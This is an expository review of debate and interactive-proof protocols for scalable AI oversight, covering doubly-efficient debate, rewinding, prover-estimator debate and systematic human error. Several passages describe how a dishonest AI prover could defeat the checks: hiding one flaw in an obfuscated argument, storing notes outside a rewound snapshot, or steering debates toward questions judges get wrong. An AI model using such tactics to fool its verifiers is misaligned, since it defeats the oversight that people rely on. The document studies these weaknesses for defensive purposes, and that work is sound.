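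Aaronson and Wigderson also describe an observation by Juma and colleagues that shows how much one such answer can reveal. In our field, one half is 51, because 2·51 leaves a remainder of 1. The lawyer's polynomial has the value 26 at y = z = 51, and four times 26 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the number of combinations the lawyer accepts. With 100 features, one answer at the corresponding point would give the number of acceptable contracts among 2¹⁰⁰, up to multiples of the prime, which nobody could ask a person to provide.

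*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) shows that no other proof could avoid this step for random oracles. It proves that for almost all oracles, a single prover with a polynomial-time verifier cannot reach all of PSPACE, or even all of co-NP. The contract example shows why. Suppose a prover claims that the lawyer would accept all 2¹⁰⁰ possible contracts, but the lawyer would in fact reject one. A verifier who asks about a million of them at random has about one chance in 10²⁴ of finding it, and the prover has no reason to help. In a debate, an opponent could name that contract.

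### The relativisation heuristic

A result relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Complexity theorists originally developed the idea to study the limits of proof methods. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no proof method that works with every oracle can settle P versus NP.

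In 2025, AISI researchers used relativisation as a test for oversight methods. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes them as saying that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. They reason that people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit and evaluate it at field elements. Debate passes the test because the debaters choose only true or false values, so the judge gets only ordinary questions.

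AISI compared what is needed to reach three complexity classes with and without this requirement. The largest, RE, contains the problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer, such as whether a given program stops.

| Class | If the result need not relativise | If it must relativise |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers, each of whom can be questioned afresh, as in cross-examination |
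| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point into a store of unlimited size |

The results in the middle column hold whatever the provers' motives. The provers may lie, and in the NEXP row they may also agree on a strategy beforehand. The results in the right-hand column assume that the provers compete and play optimally. Neither column therefore supports an argument that combines a complexity class from the middle column with a human judge from the right-hand column. The RE row has little practical importance, because no real computer has unlimited storage.

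AISI calls this a heuristic, partly because nobody has defined exactly which results count as non-relativising. Somebody might also find a useful application that breaks the rule. An oversight method can pass the test and still fail, because an oracle that both sides can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not what the AI systems know and can't explain.

The test also doesn't apply when the verifier is stronger than a person. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which developers train to give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verification program. Suppose such a model reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and adds that 21 = 7·462 − 3·1,071. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation shows that every common divisor also divides 21, so none can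 be larger. The verifier will almost never accept a false proof on any input, but the model only has to produce good proofs on most of the inputs it is likely to meet. A badly trained model therefore fails to convince the verifier rather than misleading it. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that this work covers computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes a lawyer's opinion of a contract.

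Developers often replace the human judge with a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Because they know its weights, the network is an ordinary computation that they can turn into polynomials. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists existing proof systems for the outputs of neural networks, including large language models. With such a system, a single prover can show that the network approved a contract. The proof doesn't show that a lawyer would have approved it, because that depends on how accurately the network predicts human judgement.

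### Why an arbitrary computation allows no shortcut

The result of Chang and colleagues concerns very hard problems, but many practical tasks are merely too expensive. A company could pay people to answer 10,000 questions about every output of a model, but would like to use an untrusted AI system to reduce that to 100. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that no single-prover method can do this for every computation. If a computation takes t steps and can query a random oracle, the verifier may need a number of oracle queries proportional to t, roughly as many as it would need to run the computation itself. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages and the method only has to stop cheating provers with limited computing power.

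To see why, suppose the procedure asks people 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. The true number is even, but a dishonest prover claims it is odd. The prover picks one question at random and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that answer were the opposite. The verifier can detect this only by asking someone that question. If it asks 100 of the questions, it has about a 1% chance of including that one, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as it would accept a true one. Cheating also takes about as much computation as honesty, because the dishonest prover runs the honest prover's program with one answer changed.

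Barbara and colleagues also prove that when the prover has to supply a witness, its messages may need to be about as long as the witness, even if the verifier can ask far more questions than the computation uses. So people can't avoid reading long messages by reading a short summary and asking more questions about it.

### Robust computations

In the example of odd and even numbers, a single wrong answer always changes the result. *How to Avoid Debate* considers computations where it doesn't, and calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If ε is 5%, a prover has to falsify more than 5% of the answers to pass off a false result, and random checks will probably find one of them.

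The simplest of the paper's protocols works like this:

1. The prover runs the whole procedure and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record, called a hash tree. It can later reveal any entry and show that it matches the fingerprint, but it can't feasibly change an entry.
3. It proves that the record is consistent, meaning that the procedure would ask exactly these questions if it received these answers, and would reach the claimed result.
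4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If ε is 5%, the verifier asks 40 questions, whether the full procedure has 10,000 or 10 million. A prover with a false result has at most a 13% chance that all 40 answers are genuine, and repeating the protocol reduces that chance.

The third step can use a classical proof, even though such proofs fail for oracles, because the answers are ordinary data once the prover has written them down. The statement "this record is consistent" no longer involves the lawyer, so the prover and verifier can turn it into polynomials. The lawyer only has to answer questions about ordinary contracts in the fourth step.

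The hash tree protects the verifier only against provers who can't break the cryptography. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives protocols that work against provers with unlimited computing power. These protocols don't use the fingerprint, so they need another way to stop a prover from inventing the record as it goes along. If the procedure fixes all its questions in advance, the verifier makes the prover show that each requested question is the right one. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends checksums of the record, and the verifier then works backwards through the levels of follow-up questions, which takes more queries.

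The paper also has a protocol for computations that are not robust, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at field elements. The prover encodes its questions as a polynomial G and the recorded answers as a polynomial F. The verifier picks a random field element u and uses one oracle query to check whether the oracle's answer at G(u) equals F(u). If any recorded answer is wrong, F(u) and the oracle's answer at G(u) are different polynomials in u, so they agree at only a tiny share of points. The protocol suits a database whose operator can calculate the oracle's values at the extra field elements from the stored data, but it doesn't suit a person.

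Aaronson and Wigderson studied such extended oracles in 2008. They say that an inclusion between complexity classes algebrises if it holds whenever the larger class gets the extended oracle and the smaller class gets the ordinary one. They proved that IP = PSPACE algebrises, so a single prover can still reach PSPACE if the verifier has an oracle that answers queries at field elements. Human judgement doesn't qualify as such an oracle only because nobody can extend it in this way.

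### Rewinding the prover

A verifier who controls the computer an AI system runs on doesn't need the fingerprint. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the prover computes the whole record but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves a snapshot of the prover, asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. As in cross-examination, the restored prover can't base its reply on the earlier request. The reply for each entry is therefore fixed once the snapshot is saved, as if the prover had handed over the whole record.

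The main theorem covers any computation that is ε-robust on the input in question. The verifier first processes the description of the computation once, which takes about as long as running it. After that:

- An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and spends an amount of time proportional to the size of the computation.
- A dishonest prover succeeds with probability at most one-third, even with unlimited computing power, and repetition reduces this as far as the verifier likes.
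- The verifier asks about 1.8/ε questions of the oracle, and its running time depends on ε and on the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithmic factors.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the snapshot. An AI agent that can write to a shared file or send a message could record which entry the verifier asked for, and its restored copy could read the note. If the prover may consult a human expert between requests, the expert's memory of the previous question can serve the same purpose, because restoring the model doesn't erase it. Developers can prevent such outside storage for a model with no network access, but this would be much harder for an agent working on live systems.

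The researchers tested the protocol on a variant of the MNIST debate experiment. The oracle answers whether a judge like the one in that experiment would name a given digit from a given set of six bright pixels. The computation asks about many random sets from the same image and reports whether most of the answers are "yes". The largest version asks about 67 million (2²⁶) questions. At every size from 256 questions up, the verifier needed to ask a median of 74 to 80 questions, typically 76, and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Counting only table lookups, the verifier became faster than running the computation directly at about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

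The verifier could ask so few questions because the results were unusually robust to wrong answers. The researchers picked 50 images whose smallest version could tolerate at least one-eighth wrong answers, and the typical computation could tolerate about 30%. If a computation could tolerate only 1%, the verifier would need about 2,800 questions to reach the same level of confidence. The paper also points out that the verifier didn't need the prover for this task, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about 76 answers itself. The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes, but it doesn't test a task that requires the protocol.

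The researchers also knew how robust each computation was because they had all the answers. A supervisor who hasn't run the full procedure doesn't know ε, so they don't know how many answers to check.

Human judgement raises another difficulty, because the honest prover has to know the oracle's answer to every question. In the experiment, the prover looked up the answers in a table. If the oracle is a group of human raters, the AI system has to predict their answers, because asking them every question would defeat the purpose. The verifier rejects the whole result if any checked answer is wrong, so an honest system that predicts the raters correctly 98% of the time would pass 76 checks only about 22% of the time. A verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then have to check more answers to distinguish an honest system that makes mistakes from a dishonest one.

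The table compares the protocols for a computation that still works when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The chance of accepting a false result is at most 1 in 2^σ, and d is the number of levels of follow-up questions.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Works against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, all questions fixed in advance | About σ/ε | Any prover |
| Robust computation with follow-up questions | About σd/ε, times logarithmic factors | Any prover |
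| Robust computation with a hash tree | 2/ε per run | Provers with limited computing power |
| Robust computation with rewinding | About σ/ε | Any prover the verifier can fully rewind |
| Low-degree oracle, robust or not | 1 | Provers with limited computing power |

Chiesa and colleagues offer another way around the impossibility result: the oracle digitally signs each answer. The prover can then show that its whole record is genuine, so the computation doesn't have to be robust and the verifier doesn't need to repeat any questions, but the verifier must trust whoever holds the signing key. This suits a laboratory that signs its measurements or trusted hardware that runs a database. It saves much less work when the oracle is a person, because the prover can't forge signatures, so someone has to answer and sign every question in the computation.

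### Judgements that depend on one answer

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. The paper leaves open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. One task it gives as an example of needing oversight, checking that every passage of a legal contract is correct, is not robust.

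| Task | Wrong answers that can change the result |
|---|---|
| Which of two summaries do most of 1,000 readers prefer, if 700 prefer the first? | 201 |
| Does caffeine improve exam results, according to 60 studies that people have screened for flaws? | Many if the studies agree, but possibly one if a single large study dominates |
| Are all 400 passages of this contract correct? | One, if at most one passage is incorrect |
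| Do 5,000 company records show a breach of a particular law? | One, if a single email would prove it |
| Is this program free of security holes? | One, if it has a single hole |

In the contract example, a prover can hide the only incorrect passage by changing one answer in 400. A verifier who checks 40 passages at random has a 10% chance of finding that passage. To apply the theorem, the verifier would have to set ε below 1/400, and under the formula would then have to check all 400 passages.

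The paper suggests that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This protects against random mistakes, but a prover chooses where to lie. If five people judge each of the 400 passages, there are 2,000 answers, and the prover can hide the incorrect passage by changing three of them. That is 0.15% of the answers, compared with 0.25% when one person judges each passage. However many people judge each passage, the prover never has to change more than 1/400 of the answers.

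Changing the question can help. The question "Are at least 95% of the passages correct?" is robust for a contract in which 99% are correct, but not for one near the threshold. However, a 400-passage contract would pass even if its only incorrect passage were a clause transferring ownership of a company, which could matter more than the other 399 passages together.

Follow-up questions can also make a task fragile. Suppose an auditor's first question determines which department to investigate, and the next 9,999 concern that department. Under the definition of robustness, later questions are recalculated after a wrong answer, so if the first answer is wrong, the other 9,999 may all be correct but concern the wrong department. One wrong answer in 10,000 can therefore change the result.

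Debate doesn't require robustness in tasks like the contract, because an honest opponent can name the incorrect passage and the judge has to read only that one. But the supervisor loses the advantage of using a single prover, since the result again depends on an opponent who finds the passage and chooses to report it.

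## Checking whether the honest side can afford to play its part

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE puts no limit on how much the honest debater may compute. In the halving debate about a machine with 1,000 bits of memory, Alice has to write down the machine's state halfway through a calculation that may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Nobody knows a feasible way to find that state in general. If Alice can't find it, she can lose even though her claim is right. A trained model can do only a limited amount of computation, so an oversight method needs an honest strategy that wins within that limit.

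### How few bits the judge has to read

Debate already requires little work from the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to decide correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly. Their main theorem is that a function is in PSPACE/poly exactly when this number grows no faster than log n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with one extra hint of polynomial length for each input size.

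The judge can't read many fewer than log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input bits the answer can depend on. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so k has to be at least 20. A judge who uses randomness still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits. Twenty is only the minimum for a million-bit input, though the paper gives around 20 bits as enough. The paper's own method takes 43 if the judge's calculation has a trillion gates.

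The judge reads so little because the debaters do the rest of the work, which in this example includes writing out the value of each of a trillion gates. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and leaves out human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both as open problems, so a developer can't use the result to determine whether an honest model would have enough computing power to take part.

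### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed how much computation the debaters need with a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

Their motivating example is a language model that drafts a contract. A single misplaced comma in a contract or a law can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but it would be far too expensive for lawyers to read the whole document each time the model produces one in training. Suppose the instructions for checking a contract take 10,000 steps to follow. Some steps are mechanical, such as looking up a defined term, and others ask for a lawyer's judgement, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. These instructions are the machine M, and the record of what it writes at each step is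 its transcript. The debate then has three stages:

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript, predicting the lawyer's answer wherever M asks for one.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step, asking a lawyer at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, because a transcript with no wrong steps would end in the true conclusion. Bob can find a wrong step by following the instructions himself and comparing his transcript with hers. If Alice's conclusion is true and she has followed the instructions, any step Bob names will pass. Each honest debater therefore has to run M only once. For a computation of T steps, the theorem gives the debaters' work as T log T, up to a constant factor, and the number of questions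 put to people doesn't grow with T.

The protocol also works when Alice has to propose the solution. She first writes down a plan, and the debate is then about a transcript of M checking that plan. The theorem's time limit applies to an honest debater who already has a good plan, so it doesn't include the time needed to find one.

In training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions go to real people. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate with no human feedback and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

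### What "a constant amount of human judgement" costs

One question to one lawyer is enough if all lawyers would give the same answer. If they disagree, Alice has to predict the share who would say "yes", and the debate changes as follows:

1. At each question, Alice states this share, p.
2. The debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, so neither can steer the result.
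3. If the result is at most p, the transcript records "yes", and otherwise "no". The debate then moves on to the next step.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to p. The judge then puts that one question to people r times, and Alice loses if the share who say "yes" differs from p by 1/(4d) or more.
5. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

The judge has to measure the share very precisely because small errors add up. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, 99.8% of lawyers would approve each one, and a lawyer picked at random judges each passage. The chance that all of them pass is about 14%, so the contract should fail. If Alice states 100% every time, the contract always passes, even though each figure is off by only 0.2 percentage points.

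K measures how sensitive a procedure is to errors like these. If no question's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The published protocol sets d = 150K and r = 192d² log 100. For K = 1, d is 150 and 192d² is 4.32 million. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but it must be the natural logarithm because 2e^(−log 100), the bound on the chance of a bad estimate, must equal 1/50 in the proof. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the judge needs about 19.9 million answers to a single question.

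| Procedure | K | Answers the judge needs if Bob objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one question and report the answer | 1 | 20 million |
| Ask 1,000 questions to which 90% of people would say "yes", and report the majority answer | Below 2.5 | Up to about 125 million |
| Ask whether each of 1,000 passages is correct, and report whether all of them are | About 1,000 | 20 trillion |

All these numbers are constant in the technical sense, because they depend on K and not on T, the length of the computation. But K can grow with T, as it does in the last row, and in the worst case it is proportional to T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves judgement only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

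The figure of 20 million is specific to this proof and is not a minimum. For the procedure in the first row, a few dozen raters and a majority vote would be enough if at least two-thirds of people agree on the answer. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such estimates, the protocol would need only a sixth as many answers for the same accuracy. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a version of the proof in Lean, uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. But any proof that requires the judge to measure a share to within a fraction of a percentage point will need very many answers.

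The honest debaters also have to do more work in this version. In the proof, they estimate each share by sampling, which for K = 1 and T = 10,000 takes about 60 million predicted answers per question. A model that could state the share directly would avoid this. Even then, the honest side is only guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time, so a confident verdict requires repeating the debate.

### One flaw among a thousand steps

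Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. If she had written a large change to a company's software, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Researchers originally hoped that she could give a short outline and that the debaters would fill in detail only where they disagreed. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what goes wrong when the honest debater doesn't know where to disagree.

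Their recipe in formal logic lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw as thoroughly as she likes. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50% likely. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two steps is false, and which one it is depends on A. To defend either step, which we can call X, she picks another such statement B and argues for two new steps:

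- If B is true, then X is true.
- If "B implies X" is true, then X is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if X is true, both new steps are true, and if X is false, exactly one is false, with B determining which. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps. Exactly one is false, and as far as either debater can tell, it could be any of them.

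Bob knows that F is false, perhaps because he has a short proof of his own. But if he has to name the faulty step, he has one chance in 1,024 of being right. The judge can't side with whoever doubts a long argument, because a dishonest Bob could also claim there is a flaw when all 1,024 steps are correct. In both cases, one debater vouches for every step and the other says there is a flaw. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, she will find no flaw in the honest argument, but 90% of the time she will also miss the flaw in the false one. To have a 90% chance of finding it, she would have to check 922 steps.

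Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater cites a fast test that shows the number is not prime, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard but testing whether a number is prime is not. They expect less obvious cases to be harder to dismiss.

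That expectation came from debates between people. In the physics debates at OpenAI, the judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The judge couldn't identify dishonest arguments by their length and fragility, because honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the detail filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

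This evidence consists of worked examples, not success rates. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes and Christiano's explanation is still plausible outside physics. An expert often knows an answer from experience with similar problems, and the argument she could give a layperson is much longer than her own reasoning. She may also recognize from experience that an opponent's argument is wrong without being able to locate the flaw.

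They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the verifier can toss coins. Earlier results had reached PSPACE with debate and NEXP with cross-examination, but almost all of that apparent gain came from assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

### A second oracle for machine intuition

The 2023 model can't represent an obfuscated argument. Its only oracle stands for human judgement, and both debaters can predict all its answers, so Bob can check each of the 1,024 steps and find the false one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) adds a machine oracle, which stands for what an AI system can tell at once from its training. Either oracle may reply "I don't know". The machine oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some others. Each of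 these extra answers can also be reached by a procedure whose steps a person could judge, but that procedure may be very long.

Brown-Cohen and Irving expect such procedures to exist because human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, and most theorists think any reasonable kind of computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can make a procedure impractical. If it squares the number of steps, an argument that takes an AI system a million steps would take a trillion steps of human judgement.

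Recursion seems to avoid this work. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 intuitive steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, she writes down only the 1,000 intuitive steps, and Bob challenges one. She explains that one in another 1,000 steps, and Bob picks one of those for the judge. Alice writes only 2,000 steps in total.

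The saving disappears if Alice fills her list with questions the machine oracle answers with "I don't know". She can claim definite answers to all of them and get exactly one wrong. Bob can't tell which, so he would have to work through all million steps to be sure of finding it. The argument works only because both debaters are ignorant of the same facts, which is why the model needs the "I don't know" reply as well as the second oracle.

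Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob expose this kind of bluff. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the product lie. If she claims to know and gets it wrong, he can prove it. This works only if Bob can make up a realistic problem whose answer he secretly knows, but for some puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, nobody can feasibly produce even one solved example. A commenter pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". Irving replied that this would count against Alice only if Bob's problem was about as hard as hers, and that they didn't know how to state that condition in a useful form.

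### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The debate proceeds like this:

1. Bob gives a probability for the main claim.
2. Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
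3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the main claim from the one he gave earlier, and Alice predicted the direction of the change, she gains by the size of the difference. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses by the same amount.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

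Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she divides it into ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, though neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. She then picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and sends it to the judge. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She can't do better without knowing which subclaim is false.

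Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true, Alice knows this, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice says that 90% is too low and gains 0.1 every time. The payoffs therefore distinguish an honest argument from an obfuscated one, although the judge sees a true subclaim in nearly every debate of either kind. But the difference shrinks as the argument gets longer. With 1,000 subclaims, Bob could put each at 99.9%, and Alice would gain only 0.001.

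The stability condition is meant to keep this gain from becoming too small. A way of dividing a claim is ρ-stable if errors of at most δ in the subclaims' probabilities lead to an error of at most ρδ in the main claim's probability. A claim that requires all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 1,000, but one that requires only a majority can have a much smaller ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. To deny it, Bob has to imply that at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so his estimate must be wrong by about a quarter for at least one of those papers, and Alice can pick that one.

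A corrected version of the paper from July 2026 replaces the main theorem of the 2025 preprint, which contained an error. For a debate of d rounds, the new theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her divisions are ρ-stable, telling the truth earns her a certain minimum reward on average, whatever Bob does.
- If Alice often gives false answers, some strategy for Bob keeps her average reward below that minimum by an amount of order 1/ρᵈ, even if her divisions are unstable. Bob's strategy needs an amount of computation comparable to hers.

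In a simple recursive debate with q subclaims per round, where Bob picks one at random, the difference would be 1/qᵈ. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that when Bob finally contradicts himself or the judge, an honest Alice gains more than she has lost.

"Comparable" here allows for a large constant factor. Bob's strategy in the proof consults Alice's a number of times proportional to 4^q/δ², where δ is the advantage she may still have over his estimates. 4^q is about a million with ten subclaims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ with the 99 papers. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates towards the truth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds it. The strategy also has to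 suit the particular Alice he faces, so the theorem covers a game in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and can fail on any single one.

The stability condition excludes arguments that depend on every one of their many steps, such as mathematical proofs. An unstable argument can leave an honest Alice unable to earn her reward, even when both debaters know she is right, though it doesn't let a dishonest Alice win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep this protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. The 2025 preprint also proposed making arguments more stable by supporting each subclaim with many pieces of evidence and taking a vote. The evidence must then be independent, but the protocol includes no check for that. If 60 of the 99 papers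 use the same faulty dataset, the vote is about as reliable as a single paper.

### Choosing which step to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments, with a strategy that Bob can compute. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may object that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks one at random, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

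Bob uses fractional block sensitivity to decide whether to object and to choose the odds for his random pick. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, which serves as ρ. He then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of those sets, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

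| What Alice claims | Weight of each paper or passage that matters | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support the claim, since 66 do | 1/17 | About 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers support the claim, since 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 400 passages of a contract are correct | 1 | 400 |

The main theorem is that a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever Alice does. Suppose every claim in a four-level argument rests on 99 subclaims with a sensitivity of at most 4. The full argument has about 96 million steps at the bottom, but a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/256. About 1,180 debates, each with one human judgement, are enough to catch it with 99% probability.

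Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, not which of them are wrong, so hiding the flaw from him doesn't help her. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, and each side's honest strategy is the same whatever the other does. Alice's task is still demanding, because to be sure of winning with a true claim, she must be able to find a division with low sensitivity at every level and answer every subclaim correctly.

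The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better on such an argument if human judgement is available only as an oracle. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every question at the bottom is different, then Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ oracle questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. For the contract with 400 passages, divided into 20 sections of 20, ρ is 20 and d is 2, so 90% reliability requires at least 320 questions, enough to cover most of the contract.

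This doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks about only one passage, because the bound also counts the questions that Bob answers by predicting what a lawyer would say. In that protocol, Bob goes through the whole contract himself. An AI system can easily do this for 400 passages, but not for an argument with 10¹⁵ steps that all have to be right.

The bound assumes Bob learns about the steps only by asking the oracle about them one at a time. A code reviewer often has a good idea of where the bugs are before reading every line, and a model trained on millions of programs might too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether a protocol could exploit Bob's ability to solve problems like Alice's, or the limits on what Alice can compute.

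## Comparing the model's assumptions with real judges and trained models

Theorems about debate describe an idealised game. To apply one to a real system, a developer has to accept most or all of these assumptions:

- The judge answers correctly, or makes only random errors.
- The two debaters are about equally able.
- Training produces debaters who play close to optimally.
- Only the verdict matters, and not what else the judge picks up from the debate.

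An experiment can show that one of a proof's assumptions is false for a particular system, in which case the proof's guarantee does not apply to that system. It cannot refute the proof itself, which is about the idealised game.

### Random errors and consistent bias

In his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving represents the human oracle as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Suppose 70% of judges would answer a question correctly. If a developer asks 101 judges and takes the majority answer, that answer will be wrong less than one time in 10,000. If 70% would instead answer wrongly, the majority will be wrong more than 9,999 times in 10,000. Asking more judges removes random errors, but it makes a wrong answer look nearly certain when most judges share the same bias.

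M, the written procedure that consults people, can avoid a bias they share only by using different questions, and its author may not have anticipated the bias. Irving therefore suggests the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

He then changes the debate to match. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may replace people's answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob replaces. Suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's claim depends on the majority answer to 300 questions, and 260 of the answers support her, she still wins with 160. If her claim depends on one question, she loses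 because Bob can replace that answer. A commenter worried that this would rule out too much. If the oracle reported whether programs halt, Bob could replace the few answers relevant to the program in dispute, and Alice could never win unless she could work out for herself whether it halts.

The assumption also depends on which questions μ covers. People might be wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally encounter, but if debaters learn to end every debate on a question people get wrong, the verdict could be wrong every time. UK AISI's alignment team raises the same worry about training in general. Learning theory usually treats the errors that remain after training as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might choose where they occur. Bowkis and colleagues expect ordinary optimisation to have a similar effect, even if the system doesn't intend it.

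Developers can record the questions that trained debaters ask people, but they must still assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. A reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate ε without knowing the true answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts could recheck some answers. Another was that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. The second method finds how many errors the protocol can tolerate, which may be fewer than people make.

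*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumption that human answers define what is correct. The verifier is a person who may carry out a check wrongly, so the guarantee depends on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Anyone who applies the theorem has to supply both rates for their own task.

### Experiments with human judges

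Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time.

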